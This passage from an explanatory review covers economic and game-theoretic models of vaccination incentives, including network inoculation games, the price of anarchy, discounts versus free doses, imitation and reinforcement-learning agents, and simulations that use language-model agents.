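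The best incentives were larger for people who were not elderly and for less contagious strains of flu. To get a whole group vaccinated, an incentive has to cover the difference between the highest vaccination cost in the group and what protection is worth to the person with that cost. Protection is worth less when the strain spreads less easily, and flu is usually less dangerous for younger people. In the examples with a perfect vaccine, by contrast, a more contagious disease needs a larger payment because the threshold is higher.

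Yamin and Gavious also mention a non-cash incentive, which is to put vaccination centres in shopping malls to save people time. This could be cheaper than compensating people for a longer trip, and it avoids paying those who live next to a clinic for a journey they don't make. The 57 dollars is an estimate based on perceptions reported in a survey, which may differ from how people respond to money.

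### Not knowing whose vaccination helps most

A uniform payment attracts the people with the lowest costs, who are not necessarily those most likely to spread the disease. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows how much people would pay for the vaccine and how much the average vaccination helps others, but not whose vaccination helps most. Kang looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case.

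In that case, all the benefit to others comes from the people least willing to vaccinate. For example, cautious people who already avoid crowds might accept the payment while people who go out every night refuse it. Any payment that leaves some people unvaccinated could therefore miss everyone whose vaccination would benefit others, so the best policy is either a mandate or no intervention.

Suppose that vaccination is worth 20 euros to each person and that its costs are again spread evenly, this time between 0 and 100 euros. A mandate imposes a net loss on people whose costs exceed 20 euros, and this loss averages 32 euros over the whole population. The regulator should impose the mandate if the average vaccination is worth more than 32 euros to others, and otherwise do nothing.

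If the regulator knows that people who are keener to get vaccinated also tend to help others more by doing so, the best policy is a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit to others. If that benefit is 40 euros, everyone with a cost of up to 60 euros gets vaccinated. Kang considers this pattern plausible for mpox and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines, because people who expect more exposure have more reason to want them. For Covid-19, the pattern may have been the opposite if the people keenest on the vaccine were also the most careful.

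Kang offers this as a reason why few governments or employers paid people to take the Covid-19 vaccine, as some economists had proposed, and why many chose mandates instead. Kang's argument and the 1991 result against compulsion rest on different assumptions. Kang assumes that every additional vaccination helps others, including people already vaccinated, which is reasonable for a vaccine too weak to stop the disease but not for a perfect one. In the earlier example, a mandate for everyone would cost 50 euros per person, compared with 22 for the best payment.

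The worst case is also extreme. A regulator who knows even roughly which jobs or living conditions spread the disease can rule that case out, and may then do better by paying some people more than others.

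## Does it matter who is paid when infection spreads along a network?

It can matter a great deal when a few people link many others together. Paying only those few can prevent almost all infections for a tiny fraction of the cost of paying everyone. Offering the same payment to everyone may lead other people to get vaccinated instead, and can even increase infections when doses are scarce.

### The inoculation game

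Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) introduced the standard model of this problem, which they designed for computer viruses. A network links n computers, and the owner of each one either installs anti-virus software at a cost of C or risks a loss of L. A virus then starts at a random computer. If that computer has the software, nothing happens. Otherwise the virus spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach without passing through a protected one. The model becomes a vaccination game if we replace the computers with people and the software with a perfect vaccine. In this game, an infected person always infects every unvaccinated person they are linked to.

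Suppose that k unprotected people form a cluster, meaning that links between unprotected people connect them all. The infection starts in their cluster with probability k/n and then reaches all of them, so each has an expected loss of Lk/n. Protection is worth its cost if this loss is greater than C, which is the case when

k > Cn/L.

At equilibrium, therefore, no cluster has more than Cn/L members, and anyone who has paid for protection would be in a cluster of at least that size without it. Since C/L is the cost ratio r, people tolerate clusters of up to a fraction r of the network. In a town of 100,000 with a cost ratio of 0.1, they tolerate clusters of up to 10,000 people.

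As with uniform mixing, people accept an infection risk no higher than r. But many sets of protected people can break a network into small enough clusters, and some sets cost far less than others. Aspnes and colleagues calculate the total cost as C for each protected person plus L/n times the sum of the squared cluster sizes. The sizes are squared because a cluster twice as large is twice as likely to contain the starting point and has twice as many people to infect.

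### A network with one hub

Suppose one person, the hub, is in contact with 99 others, the leaves, who have no contact with one another. Protection and infection each cost 100 euros. If nobody buys protection, the infection reaches everyone and each person loses 100 euros. Nobody would be better off paying 100 euros to avoid this loss, so having nobody buy protection is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 10,000 euros, or nL.

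If only the hub buys protection, an infection that starts at a leaf does not spread. The hub pays 100 euros and each leaf has an expected loss of 1 euro, for a total of 199 euros, or about 2L. This is also an equilibrium, but the hub has no particular reason to bring it about.

Now suppose that the government pays 10 euros to anyone who gets protected, so that people are willing to stay unprotected in a cluster of up to 90. If ten leaves get protected, each of the other 90 people has an expected loss of 90 euros. Protection would cost them the same amount after the payment, so nobody else gains by getting protected. The hub has no stronger incentive than the leaves, because everyone in a cluster has the same risk. If people decide one after another in random order, the chance that the hub is among the first ten is only 10%.

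The table shows what happens if leaves respond to the uniform payment before the hub does. Total costs again leave out the payments:

| Payment | Who gets protected | Average number infected | Total cost | Public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 100 | €10,000 | €0 |
| €10 to anyone | 10 leaves | 81 | €9,100 | €100 |
| €50 to anyone | 50 leaves | 25 | €7,500 | €2,500 |
| €90 to anyone | 90 leaves | 1 | €9,100 | €8,100 |
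| €99.50 to anyone | Everyone | 0 | €10,000 | €9,950 |
| €2 to the hub only | The hub | 1 | €199 | €2 |

The 90-euro payment prevents as many infections as protecting the hub, but it requires protecting 90 people instead of one. Even the best uniform policy, a payment of 50 euros, costs society nearly 38 times as much as protecting the hub.

A subsidy of two euros is enough for the hub because protection was already almost worth buying. If protection cost 150 euros, the hub would need a subsidy of slightly more than 50 euros. The total cost would then be 249 euros, still a small fraction of the cost of doing nothing.

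Everyone gets protected once C is below L/n, which is 1 euro here, because even a person whose contacts are all protected has a 1% chance of being where the infection starts, and so an expected loss of 1 euro. With any uniform payment of 99 euros or less, there is an equilibrium in which the hub stays unprotected. A uniform payment therefore guarantees the hub's protection only when it is large enough to get everyone protected, which brings the total cost back to 10,000 euros.

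Lowering C below zero prevents no further infections, because everyone is already protected at any cost below L/n. A negative C makes protection worthwhile even if no infection ever arrives, whereas the 1-euro limit assumes that one certainly will arrive. The limit shrinks as the network grows. With 100,000 people it is a tenth of a cent, so in a large population a uniform payment has to cover nearly the whole cost before everyone accepts.

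### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure the damage from self-interest with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the star network without payments it is 10,000/199, or about 50, and in larger stars it is about n/2. Aspnes and colleagues prove that the largest ratio over all networks grows in proportion to n. It cannot grow faster because people who can buy protection for C never accept an expected loss greater than C.

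In the single-outbreak model with uniform mixing and a perfect vaccine, the price of anarchy is only R0/(R0 − 1) whenever some people vaccinate without a payment. For an R0 of 3 that is 1.5, regardless of population size. The losses in the star are enormous because protecting one person could replace protecting almost everyone else, and free-riding alone does not produce losses that large.

DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, show how much this depends on the best-connected person. If nobody has more than Δ contacts, protecting one person can split a network into at most Δ pieces. Protecting g people therefore leaves at most gΔ clusters, and the total cost is lowest when these are equally large. If protection and infection both cost L, the total is then roughly

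L(g + n/(gΔ)).

This is smallest when g is √(n/Δ), where it is about 2L√(n/Δ). The worst equilibrium costs at most nL, so the price of anarchy is at most about √(nΔ)/2. For 10,000 people with no more than four contacts each, the limit is about 100, compared with 5,000 for a star of the same size. DiCicco and colleagues also construct networks whose price of anarchy grows as fast as √(nΔ), so no general bound in terms of n and Δ can grow more slowly.

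The shape of the network matters as well as the number of contacts. When protection costs at least as much as infection, the price of anarchy grows at least as fast as √n in networks of n people without loops. In random networks where people have more than one contact on average, the price of anarchy stays below a fixed limit however large the network is. So many routes connect people in these random networks that even the best plan must either protect a sizeable share of the population or let that share be infected. Choosing whom to pay matters less in such a network, because protecting a small group can't break it into small parts.

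Making protection cheaper for everyone does not solve the problem. For a star, DiCicco and colleagues find an equilibrium in which each person chooses at random whether to buy protection, and the total cost is nC for any C between L/n and L. In the example with 100 people, if protection really costs 50 euros, each leaf buys it with a probability of about 51% and the hub with only 1%. The leaves would not buy it if they expected the hub to be protected. The price of anarchy falls from 50 to 34, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the star if the cost ratio stays the same.

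*The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) finds that agents who copy their neighbours can do significantly worse than in the worst equilibrium, so even that equilibrium may be too optimistic a benchmark.

### Less contagious infections

Few diseases pass along every link. DiCicco and colleagues consider an infection that starts at two random people and spreads only to those with at least two infected contacts. In a star, each leaf has only one contact, so it is infected only if the infection starts there, and the price of anarchy no longer grows with n. But if two linked hubs are both in contact with everyone else, the price of anarchy again grows in proportion to n. Protecting either hub would prevent these losses, because only the other hub could then have two infected contacts, and the infection would reach at most three people.

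They also cite a bound of Δ + 1 on the price of anarchy when an infection travels only one link from where it starts. If each person had at most four contacts, the price of anarchy would be no higher than 5 in a network of any size.

*The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) combines contact networks with an endemic disease that passes along each link at a limited rate. People in the model know the average infection risk but not how their own contacts affect it, so everyone vaccinates with the same probability. If everyone has the same number of contacts, equilibrium coverage is the same as with uniform mixing, and R0 is proportional to the number of contacts.

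When some people have many more contacts than others, coverage is higher at low cost ratios (r) but falls faster as r rises. In a network of 86 people in a Malawian village, with an average of about eight contacts each, coverage was higher than in an equivalent uniform population when r was below about 0.39 and lower above that. This is probably because well-connected people keep the disease circulating even at high coverage, while people with few contacts lower the average risk when the disease is common. A discount could therefore raise coverage more in an uneven network than the uniform model predicts, but in this model it would not attract well-connected people more than others.

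*Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2025) models people who choose among precautions, such as wearing a mask or staying at home. Stricter precautions reduce contact but also income. In the simplest version, a person's payoff is their income multiplied by their chance of escaping infection. The price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is at most 1.145 × e^R0/R0 when all groups mix. This bound is 4.2 for an R0 of 2 and 7.7 for an R0 of 3.

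This bound rises with R0, while the ratio of costs in the vaccination game falls. Much of the difference comes from measuring payoffs instead of costs. Suppose R0 is 3 and the only precaution gives complete protection but takes 95% of a person's income. Nobody chooses it, 94% of people catch the disease, and the average payoff is 6% of normal income. If two-thirds took the precaution, the average payoff would be 37%, about six times as much. Yet the average loss would fall only from 94% to 63%, a ratio of 1.5. The price of anarchy can therefore be large because people keep very little in equilibrium, even if coordination would remove only a third of their losses.

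Zhang and Kapoor also model a network of separate populations, such as countries. Their bound is then e^(ωR0), where ω measures how much the populations interact. With an R0 of 2, the bound rises from 7 to 55 when ω increases from 1 to 2. Simulations gave lower values than the bounds, so the true losses may rise less steeply.

When each group's precautions affect its contact with all other groups in the same proportion, there is always an equilibrium in which at most one group splits between two precautions and, within each other group, everyone makes the same choice. A small payment to one of those other groups may change nobody's behaviour, so it can matter where the government pays as well as how much. For arbitrary patterns of contact, however, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning no fast general method is known, so a government that knew all the contacts and costs could still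 struggle to predict how people would respond to a payment.

### When neighbours share the cost

The people a hub would otherwise infect have a reason to pay for its protection themselves. In the star where protection costs 100 euros, protecting the hub cuts each leaf's expected loss by 99 euros, and the 99 leaves could cover the cost by paying about 1 euro each.

In *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*, Collins (2011) lets everyone contribute to the cost of anyone else's protection. He shows that this can greatly improve the best equilibrium even in a ring, where everyone has the same number of contacts. Suppose that 10,000 people stand in a ring, each in contact with the person on either side, and that protection costs 25 euros and infection 100. People are willing to stay unprotected in connected clusters of up to 2,500 unprotected people. If they don't randomize their choices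 and pay only for themselves, at most seven get protected at equilibrium, and the total cost is at least 143,000 euros.

With contributions, each group of 50 neighbours can protect one member by paying 50 cents per person. This protects 200 evenly spaced people and leaves the rest in clusters of 49, at a total cost of about 9,800 euros, the lowest possible. An unprotected person who refused to contribute would save 50 cents, but the group could no longer afford the protection. Two clusters would then merge, raising that person's expected loss by 50 cents. Refusing therefore gains the person nothing, and Collins notes that if slightly fewer people were protected, refusing would leave the person worse off. In general, cost sharing can improve the best equilibrium by a factor that grows with √n.

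Cost sharing does not remove the bad equilibria. Four evenly spaced people could each buy their own protection, leaving clusters of 2,499 people and a total cost of about 250,000 euros. Nobody in such a cluster would pay 25 euros to split it, because each member's whole expected loss is 24.99 euros. A government could avoid this by taxing everyone 50 cents and using the 5,000 euros to protect the right 200 people.

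In a related game, a well-designed subsidy can rule out bad equilibria. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) considers two agents who each maintain one component of a system that works only if both components do. If each component works with a probability of 10%, the price of anarchy can be at least 10 without a subsidy. The right subsidy lowers it to 1, so even the worst equilibrium has the lowest possible cost.

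Concern for others can also lead the hub to get protected. In *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) let people give some weight to the costs of their direct contacts. In the star with a net protection cost of 50 euros and 50 protected leaves, the hub is indifferent about protection, but getting it would reduce the unprotected leaves' expected losses by about 2,400 euros in total. If the hub gave those losses a weight of 0.1%, the reduction would be worth 2.40 euros to it, enough to make it choose protection. A leaf's protection directly helps only one contact, so the same concern has little effect on the leaves' decisions.

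Meier and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium when players care about their friends never costs more than the worst equilibrium when they are purely selfish. But the total cost can rise again as players give more weight to their friends' welfare. The benefit also depends on the network. Where everyone is in contact with everyone else, the worst selfish equilibrium costs at most a third more than the worst one among friends.

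### Finding the right people when doses are scarce

The hub of a star is easy to identify, but the best people to protect in a real network are harder to find. Aspnes and colleagues show that finding the set with the lowest total cost is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. They give a fast method whose total cost is at most on the order of log² n times the minimum, where n is the number of people in the network. This method still requires a map of everyone's contacts, which a health department rarely has.

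A price can help direct doses to well-connected people if they know that they are at higher risk. *Policy Trap and Optimal Subsidization Policy under Limited Supply of Vaccines* assumes that they do. In its model, people with more contacts are keener to get vaccinated and respond less to price. The network is scale-free, so most people have few contacts and a few have very many. Recovery gives no immunity, and there are never enough doses for everyone who wants one.

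A uniform subsidy then always increases the share of people infected. Suppose 100 well-connected people and 900 others compete for 100 doses, which go to whoever comes first. At full price, 80 of the well-connected and 180 of the others want a dose, so the well-connected get about 31. A subsidy raises demand to 90 and 540, and the well-connected then get only about 14.

This "policy trap" depends on the shortage of doses. With enough doses for everyone, a low enough price would eliminate the disease in the same model. The trap also depends on well-connected people being more eager to be vaccinated. In the inoculation game, the hub has no more reason to buy protection than a leaf does, so a high price would not direct scarce doses to the hub.

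The government could instead subsidise only certain people, using a proxy such as age or income to guess who has many contacts. In the model, this does better than no subsidy only if ranking people by the proxy gives an order close enough to ranking them by number of contacts. With a poor proxy, the subsidy again draws doses away from the people who spread the disease most. If very well-connected people are too common, even a perfect proxy achieves almost nothing, because the available doses reach only a small fraction of them.

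According to the study, governments often give priority to pregnant women, infants, elderly people and those with weak immune systems, who are more likely to catch the disease or to suffer badly from it. Belonging to one of these groups may be a poor indicator of having many contacts. But the model counts every infection equally, so a programme that fails by this measure could still prevent the most serious illness.

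## Are discounts or free doses better, and do learning agents respond as rational ones do?

If everyone weighs the vaccine against the true risk of infection, a discount does at least as well as spending the same money on free doses, because most free doses go to people who would otherwise have paid. In simulations where people copy one another, free doses usually do better. Changing vaccination from a small cost to a small gain also affects health far more when people copy one another than when they are rational, but almost no simulations test costs below zero.

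### Why free doses displace paid ones

Giving some people free doses does not change the cost ratio r for everyone else, so total coverage among identical, rational people stays the same. With a 20-euro vaccine, a 100-euro infection and an R0 of 3, 62,800 people in the town of 100,000 would vaccinate at their own expense. Fewer free doses than that would only replace paid ones.

A discount lowers r for everyone who hasn't decided yet, so it reduces the epidemic. The table compares discounts and free doses on equal budgets. As before, a free dose covers time and discomfort as well as the price.

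| Budget | Free doses | Infected with free doses | Discount | Infected with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.65 million | 32,400 | 7,440 | €10.00 | 3,510 |
| €1.20 million | 60,000 | 7,440 | €18.10 | 640 |
| €1.30 million | 65,000 | 3,280 | €19.50 | 170 |
| €1.33 million | 66,700 | 0 | €20.00 | 0 |

The two policies draw level at the herd immunity threshold, where the discount covers the whole cost too.

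If the vaccine cost 150 euros, nobody would buy it without a subsidy, so free doses would not replace any purchases. A discount would still vaccinate more people, because the government would pay only part of the cost of each dose. With about 890,000 euros, the government could take 60 euros off the cost and reach 15% coverage, or give free doses to 6% of people.

The gap between discounts and free doses narrows when people have different vaccination costs. Suppose these costs range evenly from 0 to 100 euros, and the government vaccinates a random 30% of the town, compensating each person exactly. Nearly half of the recipients would not otherwise have been vaccinated, so coverage rises from 53% to 58% and the share infected falls from 25% to 17%. A discount on the same budget would lower the share infected to 14%. Exact compensation is also a generous assumption, since no government knows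 each person's cost, which includes any dislike of needles.

### Choosing with some noise

Simulated people rarely calculate an equilibrium. In a typical simulation, one epidemic season follows another, and people can change their minds in between. Many models use the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics, which gives the probability of taking an option as

1/(1 + exp(−κΔ)).

Here Δ is how much better off the option would make the person, measured in units of the cost of an infection, and κ is the person's sensitivity to that difference. When κ is zero, people choose either option with equal probability, and when it is very large, they always take the better one. Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks* that a population of people who always take the better option settles at the Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary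 vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* uses the equivalent of κ = 10 and calls it the standard convention.

If people apply the rule to their own prospects, Δ is φ − r. If vaccination brings a net gain of 10 euros and the disease has stopped spreading, a vaccinated person is 10 euros better off than a free-rider who stayed healthy, so rational people would all vaccinate. With κ = 10, however, κΔ is only 1, and people who follow the rule vaccinate with a probability of 73%. That probability would reach 99% at a net gain of 46 euros.

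A net cost of zero no longer ends the outbreak either. Without any risk of infection, only half of these people would vaccinate, below the threshold of 66.7%. The disease therefore keeps spreading until fear of it brings coverage to 65.5%, and 2.2% of people catch it. To stop an outbreak, the net gain from vaccinating must be at least ln(R0 − 1)/κ times the cost of an infection. That is 7 euros for an R0 of 3 and 27 euros for an R0 of 16. If R0 is below 2, the outbreak stops even when vaccinating has a small net cost, because many people vaccinate by chance.

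Noise of this kind has the same effect as differences in cost. A population of identical people with κ = 10 behaves like one of rational people whose costs follow a bell-shaped curve around the average. The randomness in people's choices may therefore reflect reasons that the modeller cannot observe.

### Copying other people's results

After each season, an imitator picks a neighbour and compares how the two of them fared, without estimating the risk of infection. If the neighbour made the other choice, the imitator switches with the probability given by the Fermi rule.

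Suppose that r is 0.2 and κ is 10. A vaccinated person who looks at a healthy free-rider gives up the vaccine with a probability of 88%. An infected person who looks at a vaccinated one is almost certain to take it up. Coverage stops changing when these flows balance. In a well-mixed population, the equations in Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of behavioral response and vaccination policy on epidemic spreading*, put the balance at

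φ = tanh(κr/2) / [tanh(κr/2) + tanh(κ(1 − r)/2)],

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table compares imitators with the other two kinds of people when R0 is 3. Each cell gives coverage, with the share infected in brackets, and κ is 10 for both noisy choosers and imitators.

| Cost ratio (r) | Rational people | Noisy choosers | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% (23%) | 53% (24%) | 54% (23%) |
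| 0.2 | 63% (7.4%) | 62% (9.5%) | 56% (19%) |
| 0.1 | 65% (3.5%) | 64% (5.7%) | 60% (13%) |
| 0 | 67% or more (0%) | 65.5% (2.2%) | 67% or more (0%) |
| −0.05 | 100% (0%) | 66.4% (0.6%) | 100% (0%) |
| −0.1 | 100% (0%) | 73% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| −0.3 | 100% (0%) | 95% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Discounts that leave a positive cost work poorly on imitators. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts infections by 85% among rational people but by less than half among imitators. Imitators don't consider how much of someone's success was luck, so they see a free-rider who stayed healthy as a success however cheap the vaccine is.

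When κ is very large, a discount has no effect unless it removes the whole cost. As long as r is between 0 and 1, every vaccinated person who compares themselves with a healthy free-rider drops the vaccine, and every infected person who compares themselves with a vaccinated one adopts it. These flows balance when free-riders have a one-half chance of infection (φ = 1/2), which gives a coverage of 1 − 2 ln 2/R0. With an R0 of 3, 54% of people are vaccinated and 23% are infected, whether vaccinating costs 90 euros or 1 euro. If vaccinating brings a gain of 1 euro, vaccinated people are better off than everyone else and coverage rises to 100%. Among rational people, the same 2-euro change would prevent infections in only 0.3% of the population.

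Imitators reach full coverage despite the noise because they can only copy choices that somebody nearby has made, and as refusers become rare, there are fewer of them to copy. With κ = 10 and a net gain of 10 euros, coverage would take about seven seasons to rise from the threshold to 99%. With a smaller gain, the rise would take longer.

### Opposite results from similar simulations

*The Impacts of Subsidy Policies on Vaccination Decisions in Contact Networks* compared discounts with free doses among people whose choices are partly random. Its network has 2,000 people with an average of six contacts each, though a few have many more. Each person judges the risk of infection by how many of their contacts are unvaccinated, then decides whether to vaccinate using the Fermi rule with κ = 5. After people have revised their choices for 1,000 rounds, five infected people start an epidemic that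 would infect 90% of the population if nobody were vaccinated.

Discounts clearly worked better than free doses. When vaccinating cost as much as an infection, about 65% of people caught the disease without a subsidy and about 15% with a half-price vaccine. The discount cost the government less than the equivalent of 350 infections. Spending the equivalent of 400 infections on free doses hardly raised coverage, because vaccination fell among people who did not receive a free dose.

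A moderate discount worked best on a fixed budget. A very small discount left part of the budget unspent, while a large one used it up on a few people, as free doses did. Larger budgets allowed larger discounts. Free doses worked much better when they went to the people with the most contacts than when they were allocated at random, even though fewer people were vaccinated in total. Many of these well-connected people would have paid for their own vaccination, but some went without it under random allocation.

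Zhang, Wu and colleagues later tested the same policies on imitators and found that free doses usually worked better. They placed 1,000 people in a network with ten contacts each, vaccinated half of them at the start and ran 3,000 seasons, averaging the last 1,000. A discount covered 10%, 40% or 70% of the cost for everyone who vaccinated. For comparison, the government spent the same amount on free doses for randomly chosen people, who received one every season. Discounts did better only when the vaccine cost nearly as much as an infection, the subsidy was small and κ was moderate. Networks with a few very well-connected people gave similar results.

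This is partly because people with a free dose never give it up. Infected neighbours can copy them, and clusters of vaccinated people form around them. Among very sensitive imitators, with an R0 of 3, free doses for 20% of people would raise total coverage from 54% to 58% and cut the share infected from 23% to 17%, while a discount would have no effect. Even here, about four-fifths of the free doses replace paid ones, and the remaining fifth add to coverage.

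These figures come from the well-mixed equations, which fit the simulated network only roughly. With the study's R0 of 2.88, the equations predict 52% coverage for very sensitive imitators under a discount, but the simulations produced about 37%. An infected person in a network soon runs out of uninfected contacts, so the risk at a given coverage is lower than the equations assume.

In their review, Wang and colleagues call the conflict between the two studies a paradox and recommend testing how a representative sample of people responds to incentives. They also describe simulations in which some people get vaccinated every year out of conviction. The model uses the same equations for them as for people given free doses, so the benefit comes from the consistent example they set rather than from the money. In the model, a respected nurse who always gets vaccinated would help as much as someone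 given a free dose, at no cost to the government.

The role-model effect may be weaker in practice. In the review's version of the model, people with a free dose have a cost of zero, the same as healthy free-riders. An imitator may copy them and then have to pay the full price. Real neighbours would probably ask whether they could have a free dose too.

### When subsidies backfire

Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2015), in *Preferential imitation of vaccinating behavior can invalidate the targeted subsidy*, studied whose vaccination choices people copy. They simulated 2,000 people with between 3 and about 45 contacts each, and set κ at 10 and the cost ratio at 0.5. The government gave free doses either to random people or to those with the most contacts. Free doses for the 18% with the most contacts would have been enough to end the epidemic even if nobody else had vaccinated.

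The outcome changed when others could respond. If people preferred to copy neighbours with free doses, targeting the best-connected 5% nearly stopped the disease. But if they had no preference, or preferred to copy neighbours who had made their own choice, targeting did worse than random allocation. Up to about 65% of well-connected people got vaccinated without a subsidy, so the targeted doses largely replaced paid ones. People with few contacts were then safer and lost interest in the vaccine. Random allocation gave some of the free doses to them, while many well-connected people continued to pay and set an example.

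Targeted doses could even make the epidemic larger than having no programme. This happened when 3% to 8% of people received them and others strongly preferred to copy people without a subsidy. The harm began only when people were about 3,000 times as likely to consult a given neighbour without a free dose as one with it, which amounts to ignoring subsidised people altogether. The weaker finding, that targeting can do worse than random allocation, needs no such preference and deserves more attention.

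The same pattern appeared in a flu example with an R0 of 1.6, a vaccine costing $27 and an infection costing $73. Zhang, Shu and colleagues used a network of 1,133 email users to represent contacts, although people who email each other may not meet.

Kuga, Tanimoto and Jusup (2019), in *To vaccinate or not to vaccinate*, identified two ways in which subsidies raise the combined cost of vaccination, infection and taxes. A government can spend so much that further vaccinations cost more than the infections they prevent. It can also aim the subsidy at people who did not vaccinate in the past, which leads people who used to pay for the vaccine to skip it in the hope of qualifying.

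A small chance of a free dose can be enough to cause this. If a vaccine costs 20 euros and an infection costs 100, people at equilibrium are indifferent between vaccinating and taking a 20% risk of infection. Suppose that everyone who skips the vaccine this year has a 25% chance of a free dose next year. Skipping is then worth an extra 5 euros on average, so more people skip, until the risk of infection reaches 25%. With an R0 of 3, the share infected each season rises from 7.4% to 9.6%, even though the government is paying for free doses.

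Kuga and colleagues recommend subsidising people who vaccinate voluntarily. They find little difference between covering all of the cost and part of it, as long as the government doesn't overspend. Subsidies were less useful when the vaccine was imperfect, and also in random networks where people had uneven numbers of contacts. With a weak enough vaccine, no subsidy was better than offering none.

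### Learning from past seasons

People might also learn from their own experience with the vaccine. *Can Influenza Epidemics Be Prevented by Voluntary Vaccination?* (Vardavas, Breban and Blower, 2007) models yearly flu vaccination this way. *Inductive Reasoning Games as Influenza Vaccination Models* (Breban, Vardavas and Blower) uses a simpler version of the model to show why coverage never settles.

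Each person judges, for each past season, whether vaccination was or would have been worthwhile. Those who were vaccinated that season say yes only if there was an epidemic, and those who weren't say yes only if they caught flu. Their probability of vaccinating next season is the share of past seasons in which they said yes, with older seasons counting for less.

As long as epidemics continue, every vaccinated person concludes that the vaccine was worth getting and some unvaccinated people change their minds, so coverage rises. When it passes the herd immunity threshold, the epidemic disappears and everyone concludes that vaccination was unnecessary, so coverage falls even though neither the virus nor the vaccine's cost has changed. If people give each past season 70% as much weight as the one after it, coverage falls by 30%, from 67% to 47% for an R0 of 3. In the standard single-outbreak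 model, the next epidemic would then infect about a third of the population.

Vardavas and colleagues found that such a population needs incentives to prevent severe epidemics. One successful offer gave several years of free vaccines to anyone who paid for the first. People who accept it presumably keep getting vaccinated after a quiet season, when they would otherwise have stopped. The benefit depended on the number of free years and on people's memory and adaptability. The offer could control epidemics if people had long memories and were very adaptable.

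Free vaccines for families, by contrast, could make severe epidemics more frequent. A probable reason is that fewer people make independent decisions. If 100,000 people decide in families of four, random swings in coverage are twice as large as when each person decides alone. Larger swings make coverage more likely to cross the threshold by chance and set off the next collapse.

This model gives vaccination no numerical cost. People prefer to avoid both the vaccine and the flu, so the model can show the effect of committing to several years but not of a larger payment.

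### Simulations with a negative cost

In the simulations of discounts and free doses described above, no one receives more than the cost of vaccination. Both studies led by Zhang and Wu subtract a fraction of the cost, while Zhang, Shu and colleagues restrict it to between 0 and 1. This restriction excludes the values to which imitators would respond most strongly.

Some incentive schemes could make the net cost of vaccination negative, even though the papers describing them don't state this. *Policy Resistance Undermines Superspreader Vaccination Strategies for Influenza* (Wells, Klein and Bauch, 2013) models a programme that gives people an incentive each time it targets them, provided they get vaccinated that season. Well-connected people can be targeted several times. If their incentives added up to more than the cost of the vaccine, they would gain by getting vaccinated even if there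 were no risk of flu.

McWhorter and Fu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis*, let the cost ratio range from −1 to 1, where negative values represent a reward for vaccinating. Their agents use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Every agent has four neighbours. For each possible number of vaccinated neighbours, it keeps one estimate for vaccinating and one for going without. After each season, it updates the estimate for the choice it made, taking later seasons into account. It then chooses again using a rule similar to the Fermi rule, with noise set by a "temperature".

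When r was negative and the temperature very low, all agents learned to vaccinate. At higher temperatures, they responded less to cost, and coverage moved towards 50%. This agrees with the calculation for noisy choosers, in which a small reward is not enough to achieve full coverage.

The low-temperature agents were also slow to respond to changes in cost. When the cost rose from below zero, they stayed at full coverage even after the cost no longer justified it. When it fell from a high level, they were slow to resume vaccinating. Coverage at a given cost therefore depended on whether the cost had previously been higher or lower, a pattern called hysteresis. As the temperature rose and choices became more random, the gap in coverage between rising and falling costs first widened, then shrank and disappeared.

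With r at 0.1, the agents reached 91.3% coverage on average over 100 runs and almost no disease remained. McWhorter and Fu consider this nearly optimal because the herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 12 is 91.7%. But an agent with four neighbours cannot infect 12 others, so much lower coverage would probably have been enough. In other runs, some agents kept vaccinating even when R0 was below 1 and no outbreak could grow. Agents that have settled on vaccinating rarely try skipping it, which may be why they do not learn that skipping it has become safe. If so, the high coverage is partly a result of agents not learning to free-ride.

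### Agents based on language models

In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) replaced the equations for behaviour with large language models. Their simulation, VacSim, has 100 agents with profiles based on an American survey about Covid-19 vaccines. Each week, the agents read news, a vaccination policy and one another's posts, write a post, and rate how likely they are to accept a vaccine. The policies include payments, mandates and programmes in which local ambassadors promote the vaccine. Each policy has a weak and a strong version, such as a payment of $10 or $50.

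With four of the language models, simulated hesitancy was at least 2 percentage points lower under strong policies than under weak ones. With three others, hesitancy rose under some policies, and Hou and colleagues excluded those models from later tests. Two more missed the survey's starting hesitancy level of 45% by over 20 points. All these models date from around 2024, so the failures of particular ones are weak evidence about current models. But they show that the effect of a payment in such a simulation can depend on which model simulates the public.

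The most successful model, Llama 3.1, came within an average of 2.82 percentage points of the real trend in hesitancy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the figure is for the best of several simulated policies, whereas the people surveyed were living under many policies at once. Hou and colleagues had also adjusted the spread of the agents' answers to match the starting level.

They also asked 18 researchers to rank six policies by their likely effect. Llama 3.1's ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the researchers' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of a result this strong would be 5.6%, slightly above the usual limit for statistical significance. Agreement with experts would not show that either ranking was right.

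Individual agents gave plausible reasons for their choices. One hesitant 63-year-old decided to "probably get vaccinated" after learning about the vaccine and a $10 cash card. Another wavered from week to week, and a third distrusted the government throughout. Hou and colleagues warn against treating such answers as forecasts or policy advice. Language models can carry biases from their training data, and early tests suggested that safety training had made them too easy to persuade in favour of vaccines. The researchers therefore instructed the agents to be stubborn where appropriate, so some of the resistance to incentives comes from those instructions.

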